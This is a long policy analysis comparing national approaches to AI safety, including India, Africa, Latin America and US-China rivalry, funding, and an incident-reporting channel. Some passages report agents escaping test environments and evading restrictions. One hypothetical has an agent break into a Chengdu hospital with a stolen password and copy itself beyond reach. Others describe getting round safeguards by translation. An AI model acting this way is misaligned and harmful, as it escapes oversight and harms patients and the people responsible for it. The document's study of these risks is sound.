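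Vij and colleagues also compared people's judgements with those of a third AI model, which would cost much less than human judges. The model disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful advice. A tester who relied on it could therefore conclude that a model was safe in Japanese when that model was still giving harmful advice after a warning.

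The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because most languages had few human judges and each test was run only once. Some translated prompts kept foreign names or assumptions that made little sense locally. A low score can also reflect a model's poor language skills rather than weak safeguards. When asked in Telugu whether a man was someone's biological parent, one model replied with nonsense about a film star, partly in English.

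### India: safety as part of development

India announced its AI safety institute in January 2025 as a network that gives work to universities and other partners. Its projects include research on machine unlearning at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur. Two other partners, the research group Digital Futures Lab and the data company Karya, are examining gender bias in AI models that advise farmers. These projects have few published results to judge them by. The Telugu tests are better documented, but no Indian institute took part, and India isn't one of the ten members of the international network that ran them.

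India's official texts recognise extreme risks. The government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control as a risk, but one of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues, the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw praises tests for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to add safeguards if its model passes a threshold. He also considers fair access to computing power and data essential for India and other developing countries.

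The same mixture appeared at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The organisers arranged it around people, planet and progress, and one of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI. Others covered inclusion, skills and access to AI resources. Safety was a smaller part of the programme than it was at Bletchley Park. Governments choose a summit's themes, so this doesn't show that Indian researchers take loss of control less seriously.

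### Training researchers in Africa and Latin America

The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains African students and early-career researchers through seminars and research fellowships. It focuses on severe risks from AI, which it considers as much an African concern as a foreign one. AI Safety South Africa offers courses on alignment and related subjects. Kenyan researchers ran the Kiswahili part of the joint tests.

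In 2025, Samuel Segun, Rachel Adams and colleagues proposed an African agenda for AI safety that starts from a wider set of problems, including deepfakes in elections, job losses and dependence on foreign technology. They want an African AI safety institute and tests in more than 25 African languages. Their priorities overlap with ILINA's, but the two groups would probably spend the next research grant differently.

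Latin America has a similar mixture. A student group in Buenos Aires, the AI Safety Hub, introduces people to technical alignment research. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking research organisation, has worked on AI regulation and on how Argentina could feed itself if a nuclear war or volcanic eruption blocked out much of the sunlight. Chile's national AI centre coordinates Latam-GPT, a language model for the region, partly so that Latin Americans depend less on models that foreigners built for their own use.

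These programmes show that some Africans and Latin Americans study extreme risk and that others have different priorities, but not how common either view is. People who apply to a fellowship on catastrophic risk are already interested in it, and the fellowship's donors may be foreign organisations with the same interest.

### Does extreme risk distract from development?

Critics of extreme-risk research argue that poorer countries have more urgent problems with AI. Models work badly in many of their languages. Some of their citizens do unpleasant and poorly paid work for foreign developers. Their schools and ministries rely on systems that a foreign company or government could change or withdraw. If a country has only a few dozen AI researchers and ten of them study superintelligence, far fewer are left to work on these problems.

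People usually reply that a failure at a frontier laboratory can harm countries that don't have one. Bengio and colleagues think that probably fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Low use protects people somewhat from a chatbot's bad medical advice, but not from a pathogen that someone designed with AI on another continent. Such a pathogen would probably do more harm in countries with fewer hospital beds.

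This reply shows that poorer countries have a stake in preventing extreme risks, but not that their own researchers should work on them. A team in Nairobi can't change how OpenAI trains its models, but it can tell whether an answer in Kiswahili is dangerous, which few people in San Francisco can do. But a government with no specialists of its own has to take foreign companies' word for how safe their models are. This seems a good reason to train a few people in frontier safety while most researchers work on local problems.

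The two kinds of work also overlap. If a safeguard fails in Kiswahili, Kenyans are less protected, and criminals anywhere can get round it by translating their requests into Kiswahili. Labour conditions are another area of overlap. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. Their labels helped to train a filter that kept such material out of ChatGPT. Better pay and psychological support for such workers would improve their lives and might also improve the labels.

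Open-weight models cause conflict, however. A university in Nairobi or Lima can adapt one to a local language, and no foreign government can take it away. People who worry most about losing control of AI object to releasing these models because they cannot be withdrawn.

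## Why do the countries differ?

The differences have several causes. American and Chinese researchers give similar answers about whether safety matters, so there is little difference there for culture to explain. Money and charity law explain much of why China has so few independent safety jobs. China's form of government helps explain why the tests under Chinese rules are mostly for acceptable content. Rivalry helps explain why many Chinese officials and engineers rejected Dario Amodei's call to slow down. How far companies are from the frontier of AI probably affects what they worry about, but it can't explain why Chinese developers publish so little.

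### Culture

In the 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, where people worked seemed to matter more to how they rated alignment than where they had studied. Those who had studied in China rated it slightly higher than those who had studied in the United States. This is evidence against some people's claim that countries differ mainly because the Chinese are optimistic about technology and so care less about AI's dangers. If that were true, researchers who grew up in China would rate safety lower than Americans do, wherever they now work.

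Brian Tse of Concordia AI told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently. His organisation works with both groups, so he has a reason to stress what they share, but the surveys support his claim.

Culture also explains the wider pattern poorly. China, India and Japan each devote between 1.2% and 1.6% of their AI papers to safety, although their cultures are very different. Anthropic and xAI are both American, yet they got the best and worst grades of the five American companies in the Future of Life Institute's index. Within two years, TC260 went from treating loss of control as a future possibility to citing real incidents, which is very fast for a change in national culture.

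Culture may still influence the words people choose, as in Japanese talk of symbiosis with AI. It may also affect how people interpret a foreigner's motives, which mattered a lot in September 2026.

### Money and careers

ChinaTalk argues that the main obstacle to safety work in China is a lack of funding. One or two of the country's 539 billionaires could pay for a sizeable field of research, much as a few donors did in America, but none has done so yet.

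China's Charity Law, passed in 2016, helps explain why the countries differ. Charities must register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and Article 4 puts their work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The government wanted private money for schools, health care and poverty relief but did not want charities to become an independent source of political ideas. The law also followed a series of corruption scandals, and some people are still reluctant to donate.

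The Overseas NGO Law may matter even more, because the large AI safety donors are outside China. A foreign nonprofit must register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities oversee the system. Shawn Shieh of the British charity ODI found that many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% of it from Chinese sources within a few years of the law. According to ChinaTalk, the Chinese government would probably refuse large foreign grants even if it fully accepted the case for worrying about AI.

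Chinese donors have not filled the gap, since they give far less than Americans.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Billionaires' total wealth | $2.2 trillion | $8.4 trillion |
| Charitable giving in 2023 | $21 billion | $557 billion |
| Share given by individuals | 22% | 67% |
| Share given by companies | 77% | 7% |

America's billionaires have nearly four times as much money as China's, but American charities receive about 27 times as much as Chinese ones, so a lack of rich people can't be the main reason Chinese charities receive less. Whether donors are companies or individuals probably matters too. A company has little to gain from paying outsiders to study whether AI products are dangerous, whereas an individual can fund an unpopular idea because she believes in it. Health and education together get 62% of Chinese donations.

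ChinaTalk's author roughly estimates that Western donors give AI safety $250 million to $600 million a year, which would be about 0.04% to 0.11% of American giving in 2023. If Chinese donors gave the same share of their total giving, AI safety would get only about $9 million to $23 million. China could therefore have much less money for AI safety even if its donors cared just as much.

This kind of funding has given researchers independence as well as salaries. In America, a young researcher can leave college, join a small nonprofit and spend years on an idea that no company or ministry yet considers important. Much early alignment research began this way, and companies and officials could draw on it when they became interested. China's state-backed institutions do useful work, but they are more hierarchical and give more weight to credentials. A graduate there who wants to spend five years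 on a strange idea first has to convince a professor or an official.

Talented people also have good reasons to leave China. According to Qian, leading Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs pay. She cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still there in 2025. If some of them study safety, their papers count as American.

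Funding doesn't fully explain the differences, though. Governments and companies can pay for safety research too, and Britain's government does. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* cites Bloomberg reports that Moonshot was worth about $50 billion after its latest funding round and that DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion. Either company could hire a safety team, as ByteDance has begun to do. Publishing the results of tests a company has already run costs almost nothing, so a lack of money can't explain why so few companies do it.

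China's charity laws don't rule out every donation. Scientific research gets about a tenth of Chinese charitable giving, or roughly $2 billion a year, and a billionaire who cared about alignment could presumably endow a research group at Tsinghua. None has become a major funder, which suggests that China's rich are also not very interested in alignment, or don't expect officials to thank them for funding it.

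### Distance from the frontier

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested another explanation in September 2026. He said American developers have so much computing power that they may perceive risks that developers in China cannot, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier*. He thought Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too, though he also wanted to balance developing AI with managing its dangers. An Oxford researcher accepts Xu's premise in *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026).

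If Xu is right, interest in safety should rise as Chinese models improve, and there is some evidence of this. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group attributes the timing of Xi Jinping's speech on loss of control to the progress of Chinese models. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, an informal post written when Chinese chatbots were much weaker, describes people in China ignoring an official statement on AI risk that had excited foreigners and complaining instead about how much worse Baidu's model was than ChatGPT.

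However, some of the risks have already appeared. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the barriers of a British test environment, and DeepSeek has reported that agents evaded its restrictions. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Chinese developers may not have seen anything as serious as the Hugging Face break-in, but they have seen enough to recognise that kind of problem.

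The gap in capability is also too short to explain the difference in what companies publish. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. If this lag were the whole explanation, Chinese companies would now be publishing roughly what American companies published seven months ago. But several American companies had safety frameworks and system cards well before 2026, and none of the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had a framework in June.

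Xu's advice doesn't follow from his premise. A company can learn about a danger from someone else's accident, as airlines do, without first building something that could have the same accident. Huawei is also the main domestic supplier of the computing equipment that Chinese developers would need in order to speed up.

### The form of government

China's government cares a great deal about some AI risks, but Channing Lee argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that its main concern differs from that of American researchers. She describes the American debate as one between safety and speed and the Chinese debate as one between control and speed, where control means the Party's command over information, data and social order. Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with competition with China.

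Her best evidence is the September essay in which the state security minister, Chen Yixin, lists six categories of AI risk. Chen begins with political security. He warns, for example, that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. He proposes stronger Party leadership, closer supervision of data and online information, better monitoring and more Chinese technology, but not slower development.

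Within the Chinese state, the security ministry and the internet regulator mostly want control, while the economic planning agency and the industry ministry mostly want speed. The latter two are central to a national programme that aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The scientists and officials who study frontier risk seem to have much less authority than either side. A Chinese developer therefore has more reason to fear breaching the content rules next month than a dangerous ability that its models might acquire next year.

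China's national standard for chatbots has detailed quotas for political answers and refusals but no test for deception. A lack of administrative ability can't explain this gap. According to the Carnegie Endowment, three early Chinese regulations already required developers to file information about how they train their algorithms and to pass a security self-assessment. Officials can reuse this filing process for new rules, and could probably add questions about loss of control if they considered the danger urgent enough.

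But whether a country is a democracy doesn't determine how careful its government is about frontier risk. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots while officials finished the rules, a delay that no American regulator could easily have arranged. Democracies also differ widely. The European Union requires developers to manage loss of control, Britain asks them to, and India favors "Innovation over Restraint" in its guidelines. On the question of slowing down, Donald Trump wrote before his September meeting with Xi that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same.

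### How China heard the call for pacing

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei argued for slowing frontier development. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. He called for a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he saw "grave danger" for America and other countries if China took the lead in AI. He accepted that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation.

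Beijing paid more attention to the demands than to the offer of cooperation. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China Daily, another state newspaper, said Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk wanted to hold back Chinese AI, win favourable policies at home and keep investors interested. It compared their plan to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

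Other Chinese writers looked for a commercial motive. In *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), Global Times pointed out that the same companies were still buying computing power, launching models and preparing to sell shares. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, went further, citing experts who said that Americans who want a slowdown and those who oppose one both aim to contain China.

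Much of this is a fair reading of the essay. Amodei did propose keeping China behind, because he thinks a larger American lead would give democracies time to slow down. A Chinese official who supported the plan would be agreeing to a slower race that his own country had already lost. Qi's version is weaker. If support for a slowdown and opposition to it both count as containment, nothing an American says could count against the theory. A commercial motive also doesn't show that the warning is false, since a company can profit from a rule that is necessary.

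Engineers objected for a different reason. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, published a blog post that spread widely. Irene Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu expects AI to match his own work within six months to a year, and is sad about it. He keeps going because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". American companies gave almost the same reason for asking their government to help with pacing.

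Liu most fears a world in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves. He wants everyone to have cheap, open access to it, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide that. He compares Anthropic permanently controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Zhang finds the comparison abhorrent, but reports that online comments were overwhelmingly supportive. However, people who comment on a DeepSeek engineer's blog are hardly representative of Chinese engineers, and DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor made him remove it.

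Zhang thinks many Chinese observers also misjudge how sincere the Americans are. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul that summer, she told a Chinese attendee that Amodei simply believes democracies should stay ahead in such a powerful technology. The attendee could hardly accept that Amodei had no other motive. She traces Beijing analysts' habit of looking for a coordinated plot partly to the Mao era. Culture probably does matter here, although it affects whom people trust more than how much they fear AI.

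The rejection continued in December, when experts at a forum in Hong Kong opposed a slowdown and argued that innovation should continue alongside safety measures and global cooperation (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down Frontier*). NDTV Profit, citing Nikkei Asia, treats the 16 models that Chinese developers released in a single month as a sign that they have little interest in slowing down. But companies had presumably begun work on most of those models before Amodei wrote anything.

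Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy, told the Trivium China Podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Her account fits the evidence better than the view that China doesn't care. *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that even the China Daily editorial called for cooperation where "neither can manage the consequences alone".

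### "But China" in American arguments

American opponents of a slowdown use China in much the same way. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* describes the reply "but China" as ending about half of all American arguments over AI policy. That is one podcast host's impression, but there were several examples in September. Trump called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to answer for what they build, but also thought it important to stay ahead.

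Qian argues that such claims often confuse resources with results. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power is of little use without advanced chips. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, although people also credit China with an advantage in data. She thinks the fear is largely psychological, so new evidence that American models are ahead does little to calm it.

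The race argument also depends on the rarely stated assumption that Chinese progress would continue at the same speed if American progress slowed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives reasons to doubt this. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which the think tank IFP estimates should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese labs make up about half of that lead through distillation, training a model on another model's outputs.

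If American companies kept each new model private for six more months while they tested it, Chinese companies would have to wait six more months to learn from its answers, so the true gap between them might hardly change. Limiting the computing power that American companies use would shrink their lead more, though it probably wouldn't eliminate it.

These estimates are rough, and some facts complicate them. Chinese developers are closest to the frontier in coding agents, which may be the ability that matters most for automating AI research. A Chinese lab that learned to improve its own models without American help would no longer depend on distillation. Still, people who argue that any slowdown would give China the lead seldom provide the evidence needed to support that claim.

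If rivalry is a major cause, each country should accept safety measures that don't affect its competitive position and resist those that might weaken it. That is largely what has happened. China is writing a standard for agents, and Trump signed an accord on auditors, but neither government wants to slow down. Rivalry doesn't explain, however, why India publishes as small a share of safety papers as China does, or why two American companies in the same race treat safety so differently.

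### How the causes reinforce one another

Rivalry with the United States puts Chinese developers further behind the frontier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that tighter rules on renting American chips and better defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months. If Xu is right, Chinese developers will then take longer to encounter the risks that alarm Americans. Export controls could give American companies more time to work on safety while making Chinese companies less interested in it and more suspicious of anyone who recommends it.

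China's form of government limits funding for independent safety groups, because its charity laws reflect the Party's distrust of independent organisations. Rivalry with the United States also makes foreign money harder to accept. The shortage of money affects what foreigners hear. When Amodei's essay appeared, China had few independent safety groups that could have publicly supported a slowdown while opposing his chip controls. State newspapers and angry engineers were much easier to find. An American who read only them could easily blame Chinese culture for their reaction, and use that as another reason not to slow down.

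### Comparisons that could separate the causes

A survey could compare researchers who moved from China to America with similar people who stayed. If upbringing is decisive, the two groups should have similar views, but if jobs and colleagues matter more, those who moved should have become more like the Americans they work with. The 2019 survey reached too few people in China to settle this. A new one would need several hundred, and would have to account for the possibility that people who already cared about safety were more likely to leave.

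France's leaders, like China's, have often put catching up in AI first, even though France is a democracy and an American ally and has no law like China's on foreign nonprofits. So one-party rule isn't necessary for that attitude. Canada also lacks a company at the frontier but has been much more willing to support safety research, so being behind doesn't always produce the attitude either.

The funding explanation would be fairly easy to test. Britain's Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications when it opened. If a Chinese ministry or foundation opened a similar fund, applications from hundreds of qualified people would show that the shortage of jobs had been hiding a lot of interest, while difficulty finding applicants would make ChinaTalk's argument look much weaker.

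Researchers could test the effect of distance by recording what each Chinese company tests and publishes as its models reach the level American models reached earlier. If the companies disclosed more at that level, it would support Xu's explanation. If disclosure stayed low, the cause would more likely be regulation, competition or habit.

To isolate the effect of rivalry, researchers could show Chinese engineers a plan for slowing down, telling some that it came from Amodei and others that it came from a Chinese scientist. Only half of the copies would include the chip controls. The researchers could then ask American officials whether they would support a slowdown if the American lead were two, seven or thirteen months. If the officials' answers barely changed, Qian would be right that no lead is ever large enough.

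## Can countries that differ still coordinate?

Countries that differ on alignment can still coordinate on some narrow dangers, and the United States and China have begun to. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and in November their leaders reportedly agreed that people must take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither step required them to agree about alignment. But the two governments did not define an incident when they announced the channel, and they have not put the military agreement in writing.

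### What the two countries' documents have in common

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents they gathered in April 2024. These included regulations, standards, company reports and proposals by Chinese scholars for an AI law. Researchers read each document in its original language and marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. They rated agreement on a subject strong if most or all of the material showed the same understanding, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of it diverged.

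| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; systems are unreliable | Using AI to improve safety; bringing officials, companies and experts together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual or hostile conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
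| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; trial schemes |

The strong agreement is mostly on things nobody opposes. Every government wants reliable systems, and most are happy to consult experts. Agreement was weak on disclosure, which matters more for an incident channel, although that category covers disclosure to the public as well as to officials.

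Countries can also seem to agree because different proposals are grouped under one heading. Siddiqui and colleagues found strong agreement that AI can improve safety. One of their American examples is using AI to find and repair flaws in government networks. A Chinese example comes from Zhipu, which argued that expanding access to language models, rather than restricting it, is a way to defend against harm. An official could support using AI to repair networks without wanting everyone to be able to download it.

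American and Chinese documents on AI both mention chemical weapons, but their tests for dangerous capabilities differ. Under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the test was how much a model would add to what someone could already do with the internet. CAICT, the Chinese research institute, grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography under "content security". A model could pass a content test by refusing to name a poison and still help a chemist who asked in a less obvious way. TC260, the Chinese standards committee, mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in one version of its safety standard in 2024, then removed the mention from a later draft.

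The comparison is also somewhat out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which President Trump has since revoked. Chinese texts now discuss loss of control in much more detail than they did in April 2024. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that policy changes quickly and that finding common ground doesn't show where talks would be most valuable.

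### Which research can rivals share?

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

Bucknall and colleagues looked for AI safety research with the same advantages. They considered four risks of working with a rival: the research might make the most advanced AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software. After assessing four kinds of work for these risks, they judged that shared protocols and verification methods were easier to cooperate on than shared infrastructure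 or evaluations.

A standard form for reporting AI incidents does well on all four. The two governments could agree that a report must state when an agent left its test environment, which computers it reached and whether anyone has stopped it. Writing the form doesn't improve anyone's models. It draws on knowledge both countries already have, and neither has to give the other access to its computers. The main risk is that each government may press for definitions that suit it. A completed report is more sensitive than the blank form, though, because it might reveal how the agent got out.

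Methods of drawing out a model's hidden abilities are much riskier to share. Testers need to know the most a model can do, so they look for prompts and tools that improve its performance. They found, for example, that it helps to tell models to "think step by step", and some developers now build this into their products. If American testers found a way to get a model to complete 40% of simulated attacks on a power grid instead of 10%, and shared it, Chinese testers might learn that their own models are more dangerous than they thought. But anyone in China who wants to attack a power grid would also have a better method, and the simulation might reveal what Americans know about the weak points of real grids.

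This is awkward, because the two countries most need to compare results on dangerous abilities. They could still work together on testing methods. For example, a model scores too well if its training data included the test questions, and researchers could share ways of detecting this without discussing power grids.

Bucknall and colleagues assessed the risks of sharing but not the benefits, so some topics may be safe to share only because they don't matter much. They also distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue a common goal separately, as when ministers sign a joint statement, from collaboration, in which they do the work together, as when British and American testers examine the same model. Most of what the American and Chinese governments have done on AI safety is coordination.

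### Scientists, institutes and the United Nations

Much of the contact between the two countries is unofficial. Diplomats call talks between non-officials Track 2, and talks that officials also join Track 1.5. The best-known Track 2 series on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together senior Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In 2023, at Ditchley Park in England, the scientists called for coordinated global action on AI risks. In Beijing the next year, they proposed red lines, including limits on AI systems that copy themselves or deceive regulators. Later, in Venice, they discussed how countries could verify claims about AI systems.

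The scientists at the dialogues can work out precise wording before officials need it, and say things officials can't. But the scientists can't commit their governments to anything, and the organisers invite people who already take the danger seriously. Agreement among them is therefore weak evidence of agreement between their countries. Saad Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, so he has some interest in finding such talks promising.

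Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the 2024 interim edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, along with the EU and the United Nations. The report gives officials a common summary of the evidence, but they don't have to use its vocabulary. In China's policy on agents, for example, "operational loss of control" means a milder problem than "loss of control" does in the report.

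China does not belong to the international network of AI safety institutes, which ten members launched in November 2024. CnAISDA, China's own network of research bodies, could represent it there. But CnAISDA seemed to have no staff of its own in 2025, which would make it hard to run joint tests. Members would also worry about sharing secrets with China. They could limit China to less sensitive work, such as checking safeguards in different languages. The network has already tested models in Mandarin without China's help. Chinese testers can use some of the network's tools without joining, because Britain and Singapore have made the software from its first joint exercise freely available.

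The United Nations includes everyone, which is its main advantage and one reason it moves slowly. China co-sponsored an American-led General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in 2024. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and planned sessions in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The dialogue lets countries without frontier developers question those that have them, but it can't order a company to do anything. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster.

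In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it partly as a way to give developing countries a larger role. The United States has meanwhile signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about the agreement on 16 November 2026, Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, objected to ideological divisions and "closed and exclusive" circles, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). Each government seems to prefer forums where it has more support, but rules on what to do when an AI agent crosses a border would still have to work between the two countries.

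### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed an official AI dialogue but did not set one up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

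The United States and China agreed in September to coordinate on AI incidents, despite a dispute over AI copying. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. China called the accusation groundless. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The exchange was part of wider trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, at their summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to establish a channel for these notifications and a regular dialogue, with the next round in November.

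Wang Zhiyuan, a Chinese commentator, suggests that a near-disaster pushed the United States and China into talks on AI. His *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells a CNN report from 18 September about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. CNN had four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. Wang infers the connection from the order of the dates, and neither government has linked the two events. Trump and Xi had already discussed a dialogue in May, so the news report can't have given them the idea.

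Before the November summit, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later.

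According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously and that humans should always be involved in these decisions. This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA found no mention of it in the written statements from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump they should work together to keep AI under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's account but much less specific.

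Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" for AI, although he had rejected guardrails in September. He did not say what the joint guardrails would require or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The leaders' meeting was separate from the officials' dialogue. United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that officials would hold their next round on 27 November. It is unconfirmed whether they met or what they decided. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column in the Chinese magazine Caixin, proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This would bring the talks closer to alignment, because developers can still fix a model before release.

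### "Super intelligence" and a shared vocabulary

The two governments don't use the same name for what they are discussing. The White House calls it "super intelligence", and said in September that the leaders had agreed to use this term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the same summit refers to the "China-US AI Dialogue". After Shenzhen, Trump said that Xi liked the term "super intelligence" too, though if Xi did say so, he may just have been polite.

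Trump's officials use "super intelligence" to mean all AI, while researchers use it only for future systems. This difference could matter if the United States and China write down what they have agreed. If the text said that super intelligence must not start a major military operation, the officials' meaning would cover targeting software that armies already have, while the researchers' meaning would cover no existing system. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen but did not go into its definition.

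Chinese negotiators have reportedly suggested starting with definitions. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites someone involved in the talks who described three subjects for November. The two countries would discuss how to classify and grade AI risks, including what makes a risk "major" and which model behaviour counts as serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a country failed to report one. The third subject was how to give China, and more countries generally, a full part in discussions of AI governance.

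This order makes sense in principle, because officials can't apply a threshold that they understand differently. But a complete classification could take years. China's standards list subversion of state power alongside discrimination and bad medical advice, and American officials would be unlikely to accept that list. The negotiators could avoid most of the dispute by starting with a few events that both countries want to hear about.

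### An agent in a hospital

A hypothetical case shows how much time countries could lose because their definitions differ. One Friday evening, an American company is testing an agent. The agent escapes its test environment and uses a stolen password to enter a hospital's computers in Chengdu, where it looks for data that will help it finish its task. The company notices after 6 hours. After 30 hours, the agent's activity crashes the hospital's systems, and doctors have to cancel operations. After 72 hours, the company discovers that the agent has copied itself to rented servers and that nobody can find all the copies.

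| What would require a call to Beijing | When American officials could know |
|---|---|
| An agent enters a computer in the other country without permission | After 6 hours |
| The incident causes serious physical or economic harm | After 30 hours |
| People can no longer stop the system | After 72 hours |
| The incident threatens American national security | Possibly never |

Experts have proposed different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. Bessent's September proposal concerned threats to national security. If each country considers only threats to itself, a break-in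 at a Chinese hospital might not meet the American threshold.

Suppose the hospital discovers the intrusion after 10 hours and traces it to an American address. If Washington waits for serious harm before telling Beijing, Beijing hears nothing for another 20 hours and must decide in that time whether this is an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche on this danger, from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. If agents got into sensitive infrastructure, he writes, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

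Chinese officials could also make the first call, and they could report an AI *anquan* incident before knowing whether it was an accident or an attack, because the word covers both. In Washington, an office set up for safety accidents might then forward the message to the people who handle cyberattacks, losing more time.

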